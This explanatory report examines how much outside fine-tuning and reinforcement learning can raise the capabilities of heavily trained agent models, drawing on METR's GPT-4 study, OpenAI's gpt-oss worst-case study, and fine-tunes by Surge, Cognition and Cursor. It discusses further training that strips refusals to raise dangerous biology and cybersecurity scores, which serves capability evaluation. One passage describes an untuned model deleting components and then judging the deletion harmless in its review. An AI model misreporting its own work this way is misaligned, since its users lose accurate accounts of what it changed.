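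Some of GPT-5's published scores leave little room for outside training to improve them. The telecom part of τ²-bench tests whether an agent can solve a customer's problem when the customer can also change things. No model scored above 49% when the test came out, but GPT-5 scored 96.7% two months later, so outside training could add at most 3.3 points there. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored 74.9%, compared with 69.1% for OpenAI's earlier model o3, and needed 45% fewer tool calls. Part of that gain may come from a short prompt about verifying solutions thoroughly, which OpenAI gave to GPT-5 but which had not helped o3.

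### Why this should leave less for outsiders

Developers now fix many of the problems that outside training used to fix, such as badly formatted commands. *MiMo-V2.6* has specific penalties for malformed tool calls and invented tool names, and withholds credit for them even in attempts that succeed. For some of the programming tasks, the reward also depends on habits such as gathering evidence and checking the effects of a change. An outside team that rewards the same habits will mostly find that the model already has them.

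The tasks overlap too. Outside teams typically train on GitHub issues with tests, and Moonshot and Xiaomi both used them on a large scale. Xiaomi's mix included public collections, so an outsider who trains MiMo on those collections may be repeating tasks it was already trained on.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect less from outside fine-tuning. When a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that 16 attempts all have the same result is p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶. This is close to zero when the success rate is 50%, but it rises to 44% when the success rate is 95%. At a 99% success rate it is 85%, so most of the compute goes to groups of attempts that provide no training signal. In-house RL raises the success rate on the kinds of task that are easiest to collect. That leaves outsiders with tasks the model nearly always solves and tasks it nearly never solves, so they have to find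 or build new ones of intermediate difficulty.

This evidence gives reason to expect small gains from outside fine-tuning, but it doesn't measure them. A developer's report can show how much training a model has had, while the gain from further training depends on what the model still hasn't learned.

### What in-house training is likely to miss

Private systems are one gap in this training. Xiaomi's general office tasks run on local imitations of real software, and Moonshot's SFT data relied heavily on simulated tools. A bank's internal database or a manufacturer's undocumented file format will behave differently from these simulations, and a team with access to the real system can train on it. Developers are narrowing the gap by covering a wide range of tasks, such as the occupational tasks in *K2-Horizon*, but they cannot reproduce systems they have never seen.

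Coverage is also uneven across skills. Cybersecurity made up only 4% of the RL tasks in *MiMo-V2.6*, and these tasks covered only the narrow skill of constructing an input that triggers a known bug in a given program. Xiaomi chose this form partly because tens of thousands of confirmed bugs were available and a simple rule could verify the crash. It regards the skill as a foundation for the much harder task of developing working exploits. In *Motif 3*, six of the seven specialist models behind the final version went through RL, but the software-engineering specialist had only SFT. An outside team might therefore improve Motif 3 more through RL on software engineering than the model's overall amount of training would suggest.

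Some harmful tasks are a special case because developers train models to refuse them. In its safety work on Kimi K2, Moonshot used automated attacks to find prompts about violence, fraud and similar subjects that would draw unsafe answers. Outside training could undo some of the resulting refusals, and these are the tasks that evaluators of dangerous capabilities care about.

Developers also train models to use fewer tokens, which an evaluator may not want. Moonshot cut off and penalised K2's attempts that exceeded a token budget. Xiaomi reduced the reward for successful attempts that were much longer than other successes on the same task, but it switched this penalty off for tasks with a low success rate so that the model could still explore. This makes sense for a product because customers pay by the token. But a well-funded attacker might spend ten times as much on one difficult target,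 and a model that has learned to finish quickly may not make full use of the extra budget without further training.

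## The case that little is left to gain

Gaps in a developer's training leave outsiders something to work on, but the gain may be small. People who expect little from outside agent fine-tuning argue that in-house training has already captured the gains a competent team could get in a few weeks, and that going further takes either a stronger underlying model or an effort close to the developer's own. If they are right, an outside team should expect to gain a few points on most tests. It may gain more where the released model refuses or lacks a useful tool, but those gains come mostly from removing an obstacle and are little evidence of a more skilled agent.

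The argument rests mainly on two experiments. METR used GPT-4 in a March 2024 study, and in August 2025 OpenAI tried to make one of its own open models as dangerous as possible.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

To estimate how large the safety margin in its example protocol should be, METR compared the improvement from OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 with the improvement METR could add afterwards. The test consisted of 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a misconfigured server, building a small website, solving programming puzzles and answering questions that need web research. METR had not used any of these tasks while developing its agents. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, and scores had levelled off by then.

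In a simple scaffold that could only run commands and Python code, the raw pretrained GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold. METR then changed the scaffold by adopting OpenAI's function-calling format, adjusting the prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. Finally, it fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of agent actions to serve as a reward model. At each step, the agent proposed eight actions and carried out the one that the reward model rated highest. Together, these changes raised the score to 38%, a gain of 8 percentage points that was not statistically significant.

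About three quarters of the rise from 5% to 38% therefore came from OpenAI. METR noted that OpenAI's contribution was comparable to a generation of models, since replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold made a similar difference. The gains from METR's own additions were much smaller. More complex scaffolding did not reliably help, and two agents built on the popular open-source projects AutoGPT and LangChain did noticeably worse than METR's simple scaffold with the same model.

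The argument seems stronger for current models. GPT-4 had very little agent training by today's standards. If METR could add only 8 points to that model, a similar effort should add less to one that has already been trained in thousands of environments.

The experiment is better evidence about scaffolding than about fine-tuning, though. METR trained the model that judged actions but not the one that proposed them, and it listed fine-tuning on human demonstrations among the obvious techniques it had not tried. OpenAI's interface offered only SFT, probably a kind that adjusts few parameters, so METR could not use RL. The 8 points are also not strictly a residual gain, because the scaffold changed and the reward model used extra tokens.

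Question answering and reasoning carried about 60% of the weight in the overall score, and better tools may help less with those than with a long programming job. METR expected "substantial headroom to remain", and thought that dangerous tasks might be further from what OpenAI had optimised for, which would leave more room for easy improvements. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% is probably too low and OpenAI's share of the gain too high.

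### OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) came much closer to a direct test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the team wanted to know how dangerous someone else could make the model by training it further. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good RL infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar compute budget, who could do a lot of additional training but not build a comparable model from scratch. They used the same RL software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few outside groups have all of this, so a small gain here would suggest that most would gain little as well.

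The cybersecurity half of the study used capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the agent must exploit a deliberately vulnerable program or decode a file to find a hidden string. The team trained the model by RL on 264 challenges, all either unrated or rated at high-school or college level. It did not train on any of the professional-level challenges. The agent had a command line and a web browser, and the team blocked sites that contained solutions. The team used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training.

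On those professional challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but still within the original's confidence interval. OpenAI's closed model o3 beat both. The team also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an agent must chain several steps into a complete attack. Every model, including o3, scored zero on these networks unless it received hints.

The team then tried three other ways to raise the score:

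- SFT on successful attempts by an internal precursor of o3. This brought no improvement, even when gpt-oss first reworded the messages in its own style so that they would suit it better.
- Internal best-of-k, in which the model proposes several tool calls at each step and chooses among them. This resembles METR's agent without the trained judge.
- Best-of-k evaluation, in which the agent makes several separate attempts and one success is enough.

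None of them added more than four points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. To estimate what a very persistent attacker could achieve, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of repeated attempts:

pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success in a single attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α describes how much each retry adds. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is 0.5, 400 attempts are only as effective as 20 independent ones, because an agent that fails once tends to fail again in the same way. The fitted curve reaches 75% on the professional challenges after 367 attempts. Someone searching open-source code for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system that many would be hard to hide.

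The small gain did not surprise Wallace and colleagues, who had written that they expected no dramatic shifts in general capabilities because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive RL on a broad range of tasks. Most of the remaining failures in the security challenges were failures of general agent ability, which that earlier training had covered. The team thought the model's "elicitation gap" in AI research was likely small too, since it had already been trained on numerous software and research problems. They did not test this by training the model further on such work, so it is an informed guess by people who knew what the model had been trained on.

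### Why biology came out differently

The same study found large gains on some biology tests. The released model scored zero on one set of long written questions because it refused to answer. The further-trained model answered and beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. This gain matters a great deal for assessing the risk of publishing the weights. But it is weak evidence that the model learned any biology, because a score of zero from refusals doesn't show what the model knew beforehand.

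Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to compliance and web browsing. Neither helped in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused on those tests, so training could not make it more compliant. Even after training with a browser, the agent did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time.

The result on one biology test, which asks the model to find errors in laboratory protocols, is closer to the cybersecurity result. Refusals were not a major problem on this test, and the model stayed below the expert baseline of 54% even though the team built extra training data for this skill. The biggest gain, by contrast, came where a refusal had hidden the model's ability. This is roughly what one would expect if the developer had already made most of the easy gains in skill.

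### How far the gpt-oss result reaches

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to comment on the study's methods. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 9 of them, including 5 of the 7 on elicitation. The review makes the study more credible, but its scope was narrow. OpenAI asked only for suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved METR's account before publication. METR also noted that nobody had asked it to consider an actor with more resources than the study assumed, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights.

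OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even robust fine-tuning would not bring gpt-oss to "High" capability, the level at which the company considers a model to significantly increase the risk of severe harm. But a model can stay below that threshold and still have plenty of room to improve.

The remaining failures are a good reason to think that gpt-oss still had room to improve. The agent misunderstood the time limits on its tools, wasted time on slow commands, produced tool calls that the program could not parse, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches. Sometimes it gave up and guessed the answer. Training had not removed these failures, but they don't reflect a limit on what a model can understand about computer security. Under METR's guidelines, some of them would count as spurious, and a person who knew as much as the model but managed time better would presumably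 have solved more of the challenges.

Part of the reason may be that 264 security puzzles are a poor way to teach patience and time management. Xiaomi's RL run for MiMo-V2.6 used about six times as many tasks in each update. Wallace and colleagues list the limited size and diversity of their data first among the reasons they might have fallen short. Their data included many cryptography challenges, for instance, but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also mention that more elaborate scaffolds, which divide the work among several agents, have improved results elsewhere.

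Their scoring of the challenges could also hide some improvement. Their confidence intervals are based on pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds. Suppose training doubles the model's chance of solving a challenge from 20% to 40% per attempt. If the attempts are independent, pass@12 rises only from 93% to 99.8%. RL often makes a model more consistent at things it can already do occasionally, and pass@12 is not very sensitive to that. It is more sensitive to improvement on challenges the model almost never solves.

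Someone who expects little from outside training has a fair answer to most of this. Developers work hardest to remove general agent failures, so a small outside effort is unlikely to fix those that remain. A team at OpenAI tried RL, SFT and two kinds of repeated sampling, with better tools than almost any outsider has, and failed. This is quite informative about what an ordinary attacker would achieve within a few months of a release, but less so about what a larger and better designed training run could do.

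OpenAI's later work on security models suggests that such a run can achieve more. In June 2026 OpenAI described an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 specialised for people who defend computer systems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*, it scored 85.6% at reproducing known vulnerabilities, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5, and was 6.7 points ahead on a test of long searches for new ones. On ExploitGym, which asks agents to turn vulnerabilities into working exploits, it scored 39.5% against 25.95%. OpenAI reports in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that the next model in the series, GPT-5.6-Cyber, also beats the general GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym.

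These gains are on much stronger agents than gpt-oss, so extensive general training does not rule out further progress in a specialty. But some of the difference may again come from fewer refusals. OpenAI designed the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to reduce unnecessary refusals, and the updated version also refuses less than the standard model. The developer also made these gains itself, with its own data and full access to the weights, so they are better evidence that room for improvement remains than of how much an outside team would gain.

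### When reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce

A second round of RL may also disappoint because the agents can already do their tasks. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that additional training with GRPO, the group-comparison method that many developers use, did not improve small agents that operate websites and could already do their tasks.

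An agent can act greedily, always taking the action it considers most probable, or it can sample, sometimes taking a less likely one. GRPO learns only from samples, so it can improve the agent only if some of them beat its usual behaviour. In this experiment the greedy agent already did better than its own samples, so GRPO had no better behaviour to learn from. The paper recommends comparing greedy and sampled performance on held-out tasks before paying for a training run, and spending the money on demonstrations instead if sampling shows no advantage. GRPO did work in a positive control, which suggests that the limit lay in the tasks and not in the method.

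This supports the view that little is left to gain, but only from RL. In a pilot on tasks where RL had added nothing from any starting point, expert demonstrations raised the base model's score by 30 points. An evaluator who tries only RL and finds no gain could therefore miss gains that demonstrations would bring. Frontier agents may well also behave differently, because the finding comes from models with a few billion parameters, and the part of the paper's explanation about changes inside the network held for the 4B model but not for the 8B model.

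### What evaluators reported in 2026

Recent statements by evaluators deal more with scaffolds and budgets than with training, but some suggest that it has become harder to improve an agent from outside. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's general-purpose scaffolds with two products that Anthropic and OpenAI optimised for their own models. Many people assumed the specialised products would do much better. METR measured each combination's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete in about half of its attempts.

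METR found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and Claude Code or Codex. When it resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's plain loop in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result. It concluded that the choice of scaffold doesn't make a huge difference for these two models, and probably doesn't for other recent ones. METR still thought that small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could make the agents moderately better.

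The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a similar trend. The best outside scaffolds helped most on SWE-bench in late 2024, when they raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the best model in a basic scaffold. The gap showed signs of narrowing in AISI's latest tests. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the benchmark had become too easy, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models.

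If the convergence is real, the most likely explanation is that developers have trained their models to do what used to require a clever program, or scaffold, around them. This is consistent with the claim that outside fine-tuning adds little, but doesn't establish it. Changing the scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that no longer improves with better tools might still improve with further training.

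AISI has said less about training itself. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open models from 2026 that anyone can fine-tune. AISI made no special effort at elicitation and judged that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" what open models can do. This is what experienced evaluators expect, but AISI did not measure the difference. AISI had warned more generally in its trends report that it might be underestimating the ceiling of capabilities, partly because it often lacks fine-tuning access.

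AISI did measure the effect of larger computing budgets, and found large remaining gains. *More compute, more capability* (AISI, 2026) reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. In cybersecurity, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the estimated time horizon at the frontier from about 2 hours to about 14. The newest models gained the most. On a test of medical conversations, however, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work.

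This may not conflict with METR's finding that four times the budget made almost no difference, because METR started from 8 million tokens, close to the top of the range in which AISI saw its software gains, and used a different set of tasks. AISI's results are a serious objection to the claim that released models already show nearly everything they can do. They are a weaker objection to the claim about training, because the residual gain compares two models on the same budget. Still, a gain measured on a small budget might look different on a large one, since a model trained to persist for longer can hardly show it if the evaluator stops the run after a million tokens.

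### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI has decided that most of its customers no longer need to fine-tune, and is closing the service that lets them train its models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets out three steps. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start. On 2 July, OpenAI also stopped new training by organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training runs until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

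Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the company's email to developers. OpenAI said it was closing the service because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. It added that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so fewer uses require fine-tuning. This is at least consistent with small gains, since OpenAI can see how much customers use the service and would have less reason to close it if fine-tuning regularly made its best models much better.

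However, the decision is weak evidence about capability. A company can drop a service that works if too few customers want it or if it costs too much to run. OpenAI's reason also concerns instructions and formats, which are the easiest problems to fix, and does not address whether weeks of RL could improve a model at long and difficult tasks. The typical customer wanted consistent answers at a reasonable price, so customers' declining reliance on the service shows little about what an evaluator wants to know, which is the most that a determined team could achieve.

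When OpenAI announced the closure, Google still offered managed fine-tuning for Gemini, and Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, argues that fine-tuning works but takes too much money and time and carries too much risk compared with better prompts and tools. Laurie Voss of the software company Arize argues that most engineers have stopped training models, while a few firms with their own specialists and computing clusters, such as Cursor and Cognition, are doing more of it than ever.

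## The case that much is still to be gained

Cursor and Cognition both take open models from other developers and train them further for programming. They would have little reason to do this if the original developers' training had left nothing to improve. People who expect large gains from outside training argue that a developer has to divide its effort among many kinds of task and leaves most of them unfinished. The remaining training can take little work, because a model that fails a task has often done most of it correctly. On this view, a small measured gain usually reflects the team's tasks and budget more than the model's limits.

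The evidence comes mainly from companies that fine-tuned strong models in 2026. Surge AI, which sells training tasks, and Cognition both fine-tuned recent versions of Moonshot's Kimi. Cursor fine-tuned an earlier version, and Makora, which builds tools for writing GPU software, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-5. All four companies profit if people believe the training worked, and they ran most of the tests themselves.

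### Surge AI's run on Kimi K2.7 Code

Moonshot announced Kimi K2.7 Code, its latest coding model, in June 2026. It has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot reported that the model scored 11.0% higher on ProgramBench and 31.5% higher on MLS Bench Lite than the previous version, while using 30% fewer reasoning tokens. A team fine-tuning this model could not count on finding the elementary mistakes that had made Llama 2 so easy to improve.

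*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes how Surge trained this model by RL alone on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of them, the agent received a real software project and a request for a specific change. Hidden tests checked the new behaviour, and further tests checked that everything else still worked. In the other 700, the agent had to produce a concrete result in a command-line environment, and a hidden program inspected what it had left behind. Each change request listed its requirements separately, including edge cases, exact interfaces and what had to stay the same, so that the grader could give credit for each one.

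The reward for an attempt was

R = 1[all tests of existing behaviour pass] × (F₁ + … + F_N) / N

where Fⱼ is the result of the j-th check of the requested behaviour, between 0 and 1. The bracket equals 1 if the agent has broken nothing and 0 otherwise. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, while one that satisfies all 12 but breaks a single existing test earns nothing. The command-line tasks had no tests of existing behaviour, so only the fraction counted there.

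Partial credit matters most on hard tasks. Surge's model made eight attempts at each task, and if each attempt has a 5% chance of passing everything, all eight fail about 66% of the time. When they all fail, the model would learn nothing from a pass-or-fail reward. Suppose four attempts satisfy 6, 9, 9 and 12 of 12 checks, but the last one breaks an existing feature. A pass-or-fail reward gives all four zero. Surge's reward gives them 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 0, and subtracting the average leaves 0, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.5. The model learns to prefer the more complete attempts and, more strongly, to avoid the one that broke the feature.

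Surge used GSPO, a relative of GRPO. It divides these differences by their standard deviation and corrects for changes in the model with one ratio per attempt:

sᵢ = (p_θ(yᵢ | q) / p_old(yᵢ | q))^(1/|yᵢ|)

Here |yᵢ| is the length of attempt yᵢ in tokens, and p_old is again the probability before the update. Kimi sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, and a small update can change which ones a token goes through. The ratios for individual tokens then fluctuate, while the average over an attempt is steadier.

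The run was small by a developer's standards. It used 64 of Nvidia's H200 processors to train a rank-32 LoRA adapter, which adds matrices whose narrower dimension is 32. It went through the tasks once, in 108 rounds of 128 attempts, or about 14,000 attempts in total. Xiaomi used nearly twice as many in a single update of MiMo-V2.6. Chen and colleagues had missed about a quarter of the possible gain on Llama 2 by using LoRA, but Mehta and colleagues cite later work that found it as good as full training for RL, because each attempt carries so little information.

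Scores rose on all six outside benchmarks that the team tried. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 | 4.7 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 | 12.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 | 14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 10.7 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
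| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

The smallest gain was on SWE-Bench Pro, whose format is closest to the training tasks. The largest was on SWE-Marathon, where an agent spends many hours building a complete system, although nothing in the training resembled such long projects. The model also improved by more than 14 points on each of the two benchmarks that ran in scaffolds it had never trained with. Training that mainly taught the model one interface, as in the experiments by Gu and colleagues, would not produce this pattern. Familiarity with the test questions is also an unlikely explanation, because Surge collected its tasks before four of the six benchmarks came out and checked that none overlapped with the benchmarks.

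### Failures that were nearly successes

Mehta and colleagues then examined the 83 of 113 DeepSWE tasks that the untuned model had failed in their own run. The median failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In 59% of the failures the model passed at least 80% of these tests, and in 84% it broke nothing that had worked before. A model that comes this close has a great deal of ability despite its low score, so a modest improvement in thoroughness can turn many failures into successes.

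They also read pairs of trajectories in which the untuned model failed a task and the trained model solved it. The failures fell into four groups:

- The model lost a requirement along the way. One task listed 20 requirements for an extension to the web framework FastAPI, and the eighteenth asked for two functions as methods of a particular object. The untuned model wrote both functions but put them outside the object, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them in the right place and passed all 137.
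- It tested only what it had built. A task asked for default values in both named and anonymous functions. The untuned model's code handled only the anonymous kind, and so did every test it wrote. The trained model started with the named example in the instructions and then tried a range of unusual cases.
- It broke something that it should have left alone. Asked to stop the elements of a website from jumping around as pages loaded, the untuned model succeeded partly by deleting two components, and its final review judged the deletion harmless. The trained model first noted what had to remain.
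- It checked its work against a mistaken assumption. On a two-dimensional physics problem, the untuned model decided that the problem was effectively one-dimensional and then tested its program on data made under the same assumption. The trained model worked backwards from a known two-dimensional solution to create an independent test, and found an error before submitting.

The trained model also built test material when it had none. On a SWE-Marathon task that called for a decompressor, it first wrote a compressor to check whether the decompressor could reverse it. Surge's data contained no tasks on compressors or physics solvers. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the training mostly taught the model a way of finishing work, and that the model already had most of the technical knowledge.

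Developers such as Xiaomi already reward careful habits like these, but Kimi K2.7 Code evidently had them only in part. After training, the model was more careful yet took fewer steps, with the median falling from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3.

The trajectories are weaker evidence than the scores. The researchers read trajectories only from tasks that the trained model had newly solved, so they were bound to find it doing something better and could not have noticed new kinds of failure on other tasks. They also did not test whether prompting the model to check every requirement would have achieved the same thing. If so, anyone could have got much of the gain from a good prompt, more cheaply than by training.

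### How firm Surge's numbers are

Each of Surge's scores comes from a single run, and the small benchmarks are noisy. The 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon is a rise from one solved task to five. Neither that gain nor the one on SWE-Bench Pro is statistically significant by itself. The pooled result is much firmer, with an average gain of 7.0 points across the five independent sets of tasks and a 95% interval from 3.0 to 11.0. (Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so the pooled figure includes only one of them.) The team also decided in advance which version of the model to test, and did not tune its training settings on any of the benchmarks.

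Two starting scores came from public leaderboards. On DeepSWE, this made the gain look smaller, because the untuned model scored 31.0% on the leaderboard but 26.5% in Surge's own run. Surge did not run the untuned model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the 14.6-point gain there depends on the public test having used the same set-up as Surge's.

Surge AI has an interest in showing that its training tasks work, but its earlier run gave less striking results. Surge trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model about an eighth of Kimi's size, on office work with spreadsheets, calendars and files. The model gained 17.3 points on held-out tasks from Surge's own collection, but only 9.6 on Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on BFCL-V4, benchmarks it had not trained on. Testing only on tasks like the training data would have overstated the improvement.

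The office run shows again how much the reward matters. With pass-or-fail grading, only 16.8% of the training tasks produced any reward in four attempts. Partial credit raised that to 82.7%. The model's behavior also changed in a familiar way. In one task, the agent had to read four library reports and write a file listing changes to the catalogue. Before RL, it gathered the right evidence but never wrote the file. Afterwards, it wrote the file and checked its contents.

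### Cognition's repeated rounds of training

Cognition had also started from Kimi K2.7 Code when it trained SWE-1.7, so its results are a useful check on Surge's. Pan and colleagues report that their RL raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 72.7% to 81.5%, almost exactly Surge's final score. Their gain is smaller than Surge's only because they measured a higher starting score, and starting scores can easily vary with the scaffold. The score on SWE-Bench Multilingual rose from 73.5% to 77.8%, and the score on FrontierCode 1.1, Cognition's own benchmark, rose from 30.1% to 42.3%. Cognition later listed SWE-1.7 at 7.6% on Terminal-Bench 4, the same as Surge's model. Two companies with different tasks and methods therefore found similar room for improvement in the same released model.

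The next starting point, Kimi K3, was much stronger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. In September, Cognition reported modest gains for SWE-2 of 5.8 points on both FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 4, and 4.5 points on both DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Someone reading only that announcement could reasonably have concluded that in-house training was catching up and outside gains were shrinking.

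Eleven weeks later, Cognition released SWE-2.1, also trained from Kimi K3 by RL alone. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) compares it with SWE-2 and with Kimi K3.1, Moonshot's own newer version of K3. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | SWE-2 (September) | SWE-2.1 (November) | Kimi K3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2 | 50.0 | 59.7 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1 | 41.3 | 19.9 |
| ProgramBench | 17.0 | 44.0 | 31.5 |
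| SWE Marathon v1.2 | 32.5 | 54.9 | 38.8 |
| SWE-Atlas QA | 63.7 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
| ExploitGym | 12.1 | 27.3 | 20.7 |

This is probably the best evidence that much is still to be gained. The company, the underlying model and the general method were the same, yet the second effort scored 17 to 27 points higher than the first on four of the coding benchmarks. Since SWE-2 had beaten Kimi K3 on all four benchmarks in the September comparison, the gain over Kimi K3 itself is likely larger still. The roughly 5-point gain in September correctly measured what that training run had added, but it was a very poor estimate of what RL could add to Kimi K3.

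Cognition attributes much of the improvement to training for general intelligence and long workflows rather than for coding alone. It also reports that, as a side effect, the share of ExploitGym cybersecurity challenges the model solved by the intended exploit more than doubled. Some of that increase may reflect a greater willingness to attempt the challenges. Even so, evaluators of dangerous capabilities would want to know that a company can more than double an open model's cybersecurity score while mainly trying to make it better at programming.

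The gains on FrontierCode should be discounted somewhat. Pan and colleagues explain that Cognition develops principles of good software engineering and uses them both to design FrontierCode and to train its models, so its models should do especially well on that benchmark. Kimi K3.1 scored 21 points lower than SWE-2.1 on FrontierCode but almost 10 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.1. If Moonshot made K3.1 by training K3 further, then it had left a great deal of room for improvement when it released K3, and neither company has reached the limit on both benchmarks.

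Cognition also got large gains from a smaller model when it added mid-training before RL. It built SWE-2 Flash from Inkling-Small, an open model from Thinking Machines with a tenth of Kimi K3's parameters. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports that the model's score rose from 0.9% to 20.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, from 17.4% to 60.1% on DeepSWE and from 3.2% to 24.0% on FrontierCode 2.0, where it matched SWE-2. The low starting scores suggest that Inkling-Small had received much less agent training than Kimi K3, so these gains resemble the older ones on small open models. They are still a reason not to assume that the largest model is the best evidence of how much fine-tuning can add.

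### Cursor's retraining of Kimi K2.5

Cursor changed its model more than Surge did. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, which is the same size as K2.7 Code, and continued its pretraining on a large body of text, mostly code. Cursor then gave the model a short round of SFT, followed by RL on all the weights. It ran the RL in its own scaffold, with the tools its customers' agents use and tasks chosen to resemble customers' requests.

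Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, up from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. On Terminal-Bench it scored 61.7%, up from 47.3%. Cursor measured those starting scores with its own scaffold, and the gains on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Multilingual are smaller when measured against Moonshot's figures for Kimi K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, which is 8.6 points above Cursor's measurement of Kimi K2.5 but only 0.7 above Moonshot's. On Terminal-Bench, Moonshot's figure of 50.8% reduces the gain from 14.4 points to 10.9.

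CursorBench has some advantages over public tests. Its tasks come from the working sessions of Cursor's engineers, so they are unlikely to have leaked into training data. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10 in the two SWE-bench versions that Cursor examined, and the median request is only 390 characters. One task gives the agent a terse complaint about an error message and a set of logs full of irrelevant warnings. But Composer 2 had trained in this scaffold on this style of request, and Kimi K2.5 had not. Some of the 25 points must come from learning Cursor's product, which is very useful to Cursor's customers but less so to someone who wants to know what Kimi K2.5 could do elsewhere.

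In an experiment on how the improvement came about, Cursor gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B three different amounts of continued pretraining, then applied the same RL to each version. The versions that had become better at predicting code earned more reward. An evaluator who runs only RL would miss this contribution from pretraining as well.

The other finding is that in Cursor's RL run, the best result from several attempts improved along with the average. If RL only made a model more consistent at things it can already do occasionally, the best result would hardly improve. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. That is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the ability was absent before, because a solution missing from a handful of attempts might still turn up in thousands.

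The effort was far beyond the means of an ordinary evaluator. Cursor spread the training over data centres in several regions of the world, and each of its computing clusters could manage hundreds of thousands of isolated environments. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor used the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of the compute budget went on additional training and RL. If that budget includes Moonshot's original training, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot had. These results are good evidence that Kimi K2.5 had room to improve, but they are weak evidence of latent capability because Cursor trained the model so much further.

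Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes how the company kept the training problems hard enough for the model to learn from. The model began to solve most of them during RL, so Cursor selected and created harder ones while the run was still going. In one method, an agent removes a feature from a working program without breaking the rest, and the model being trained has to rebuild the feature. The original tests show whether it has succeeded.

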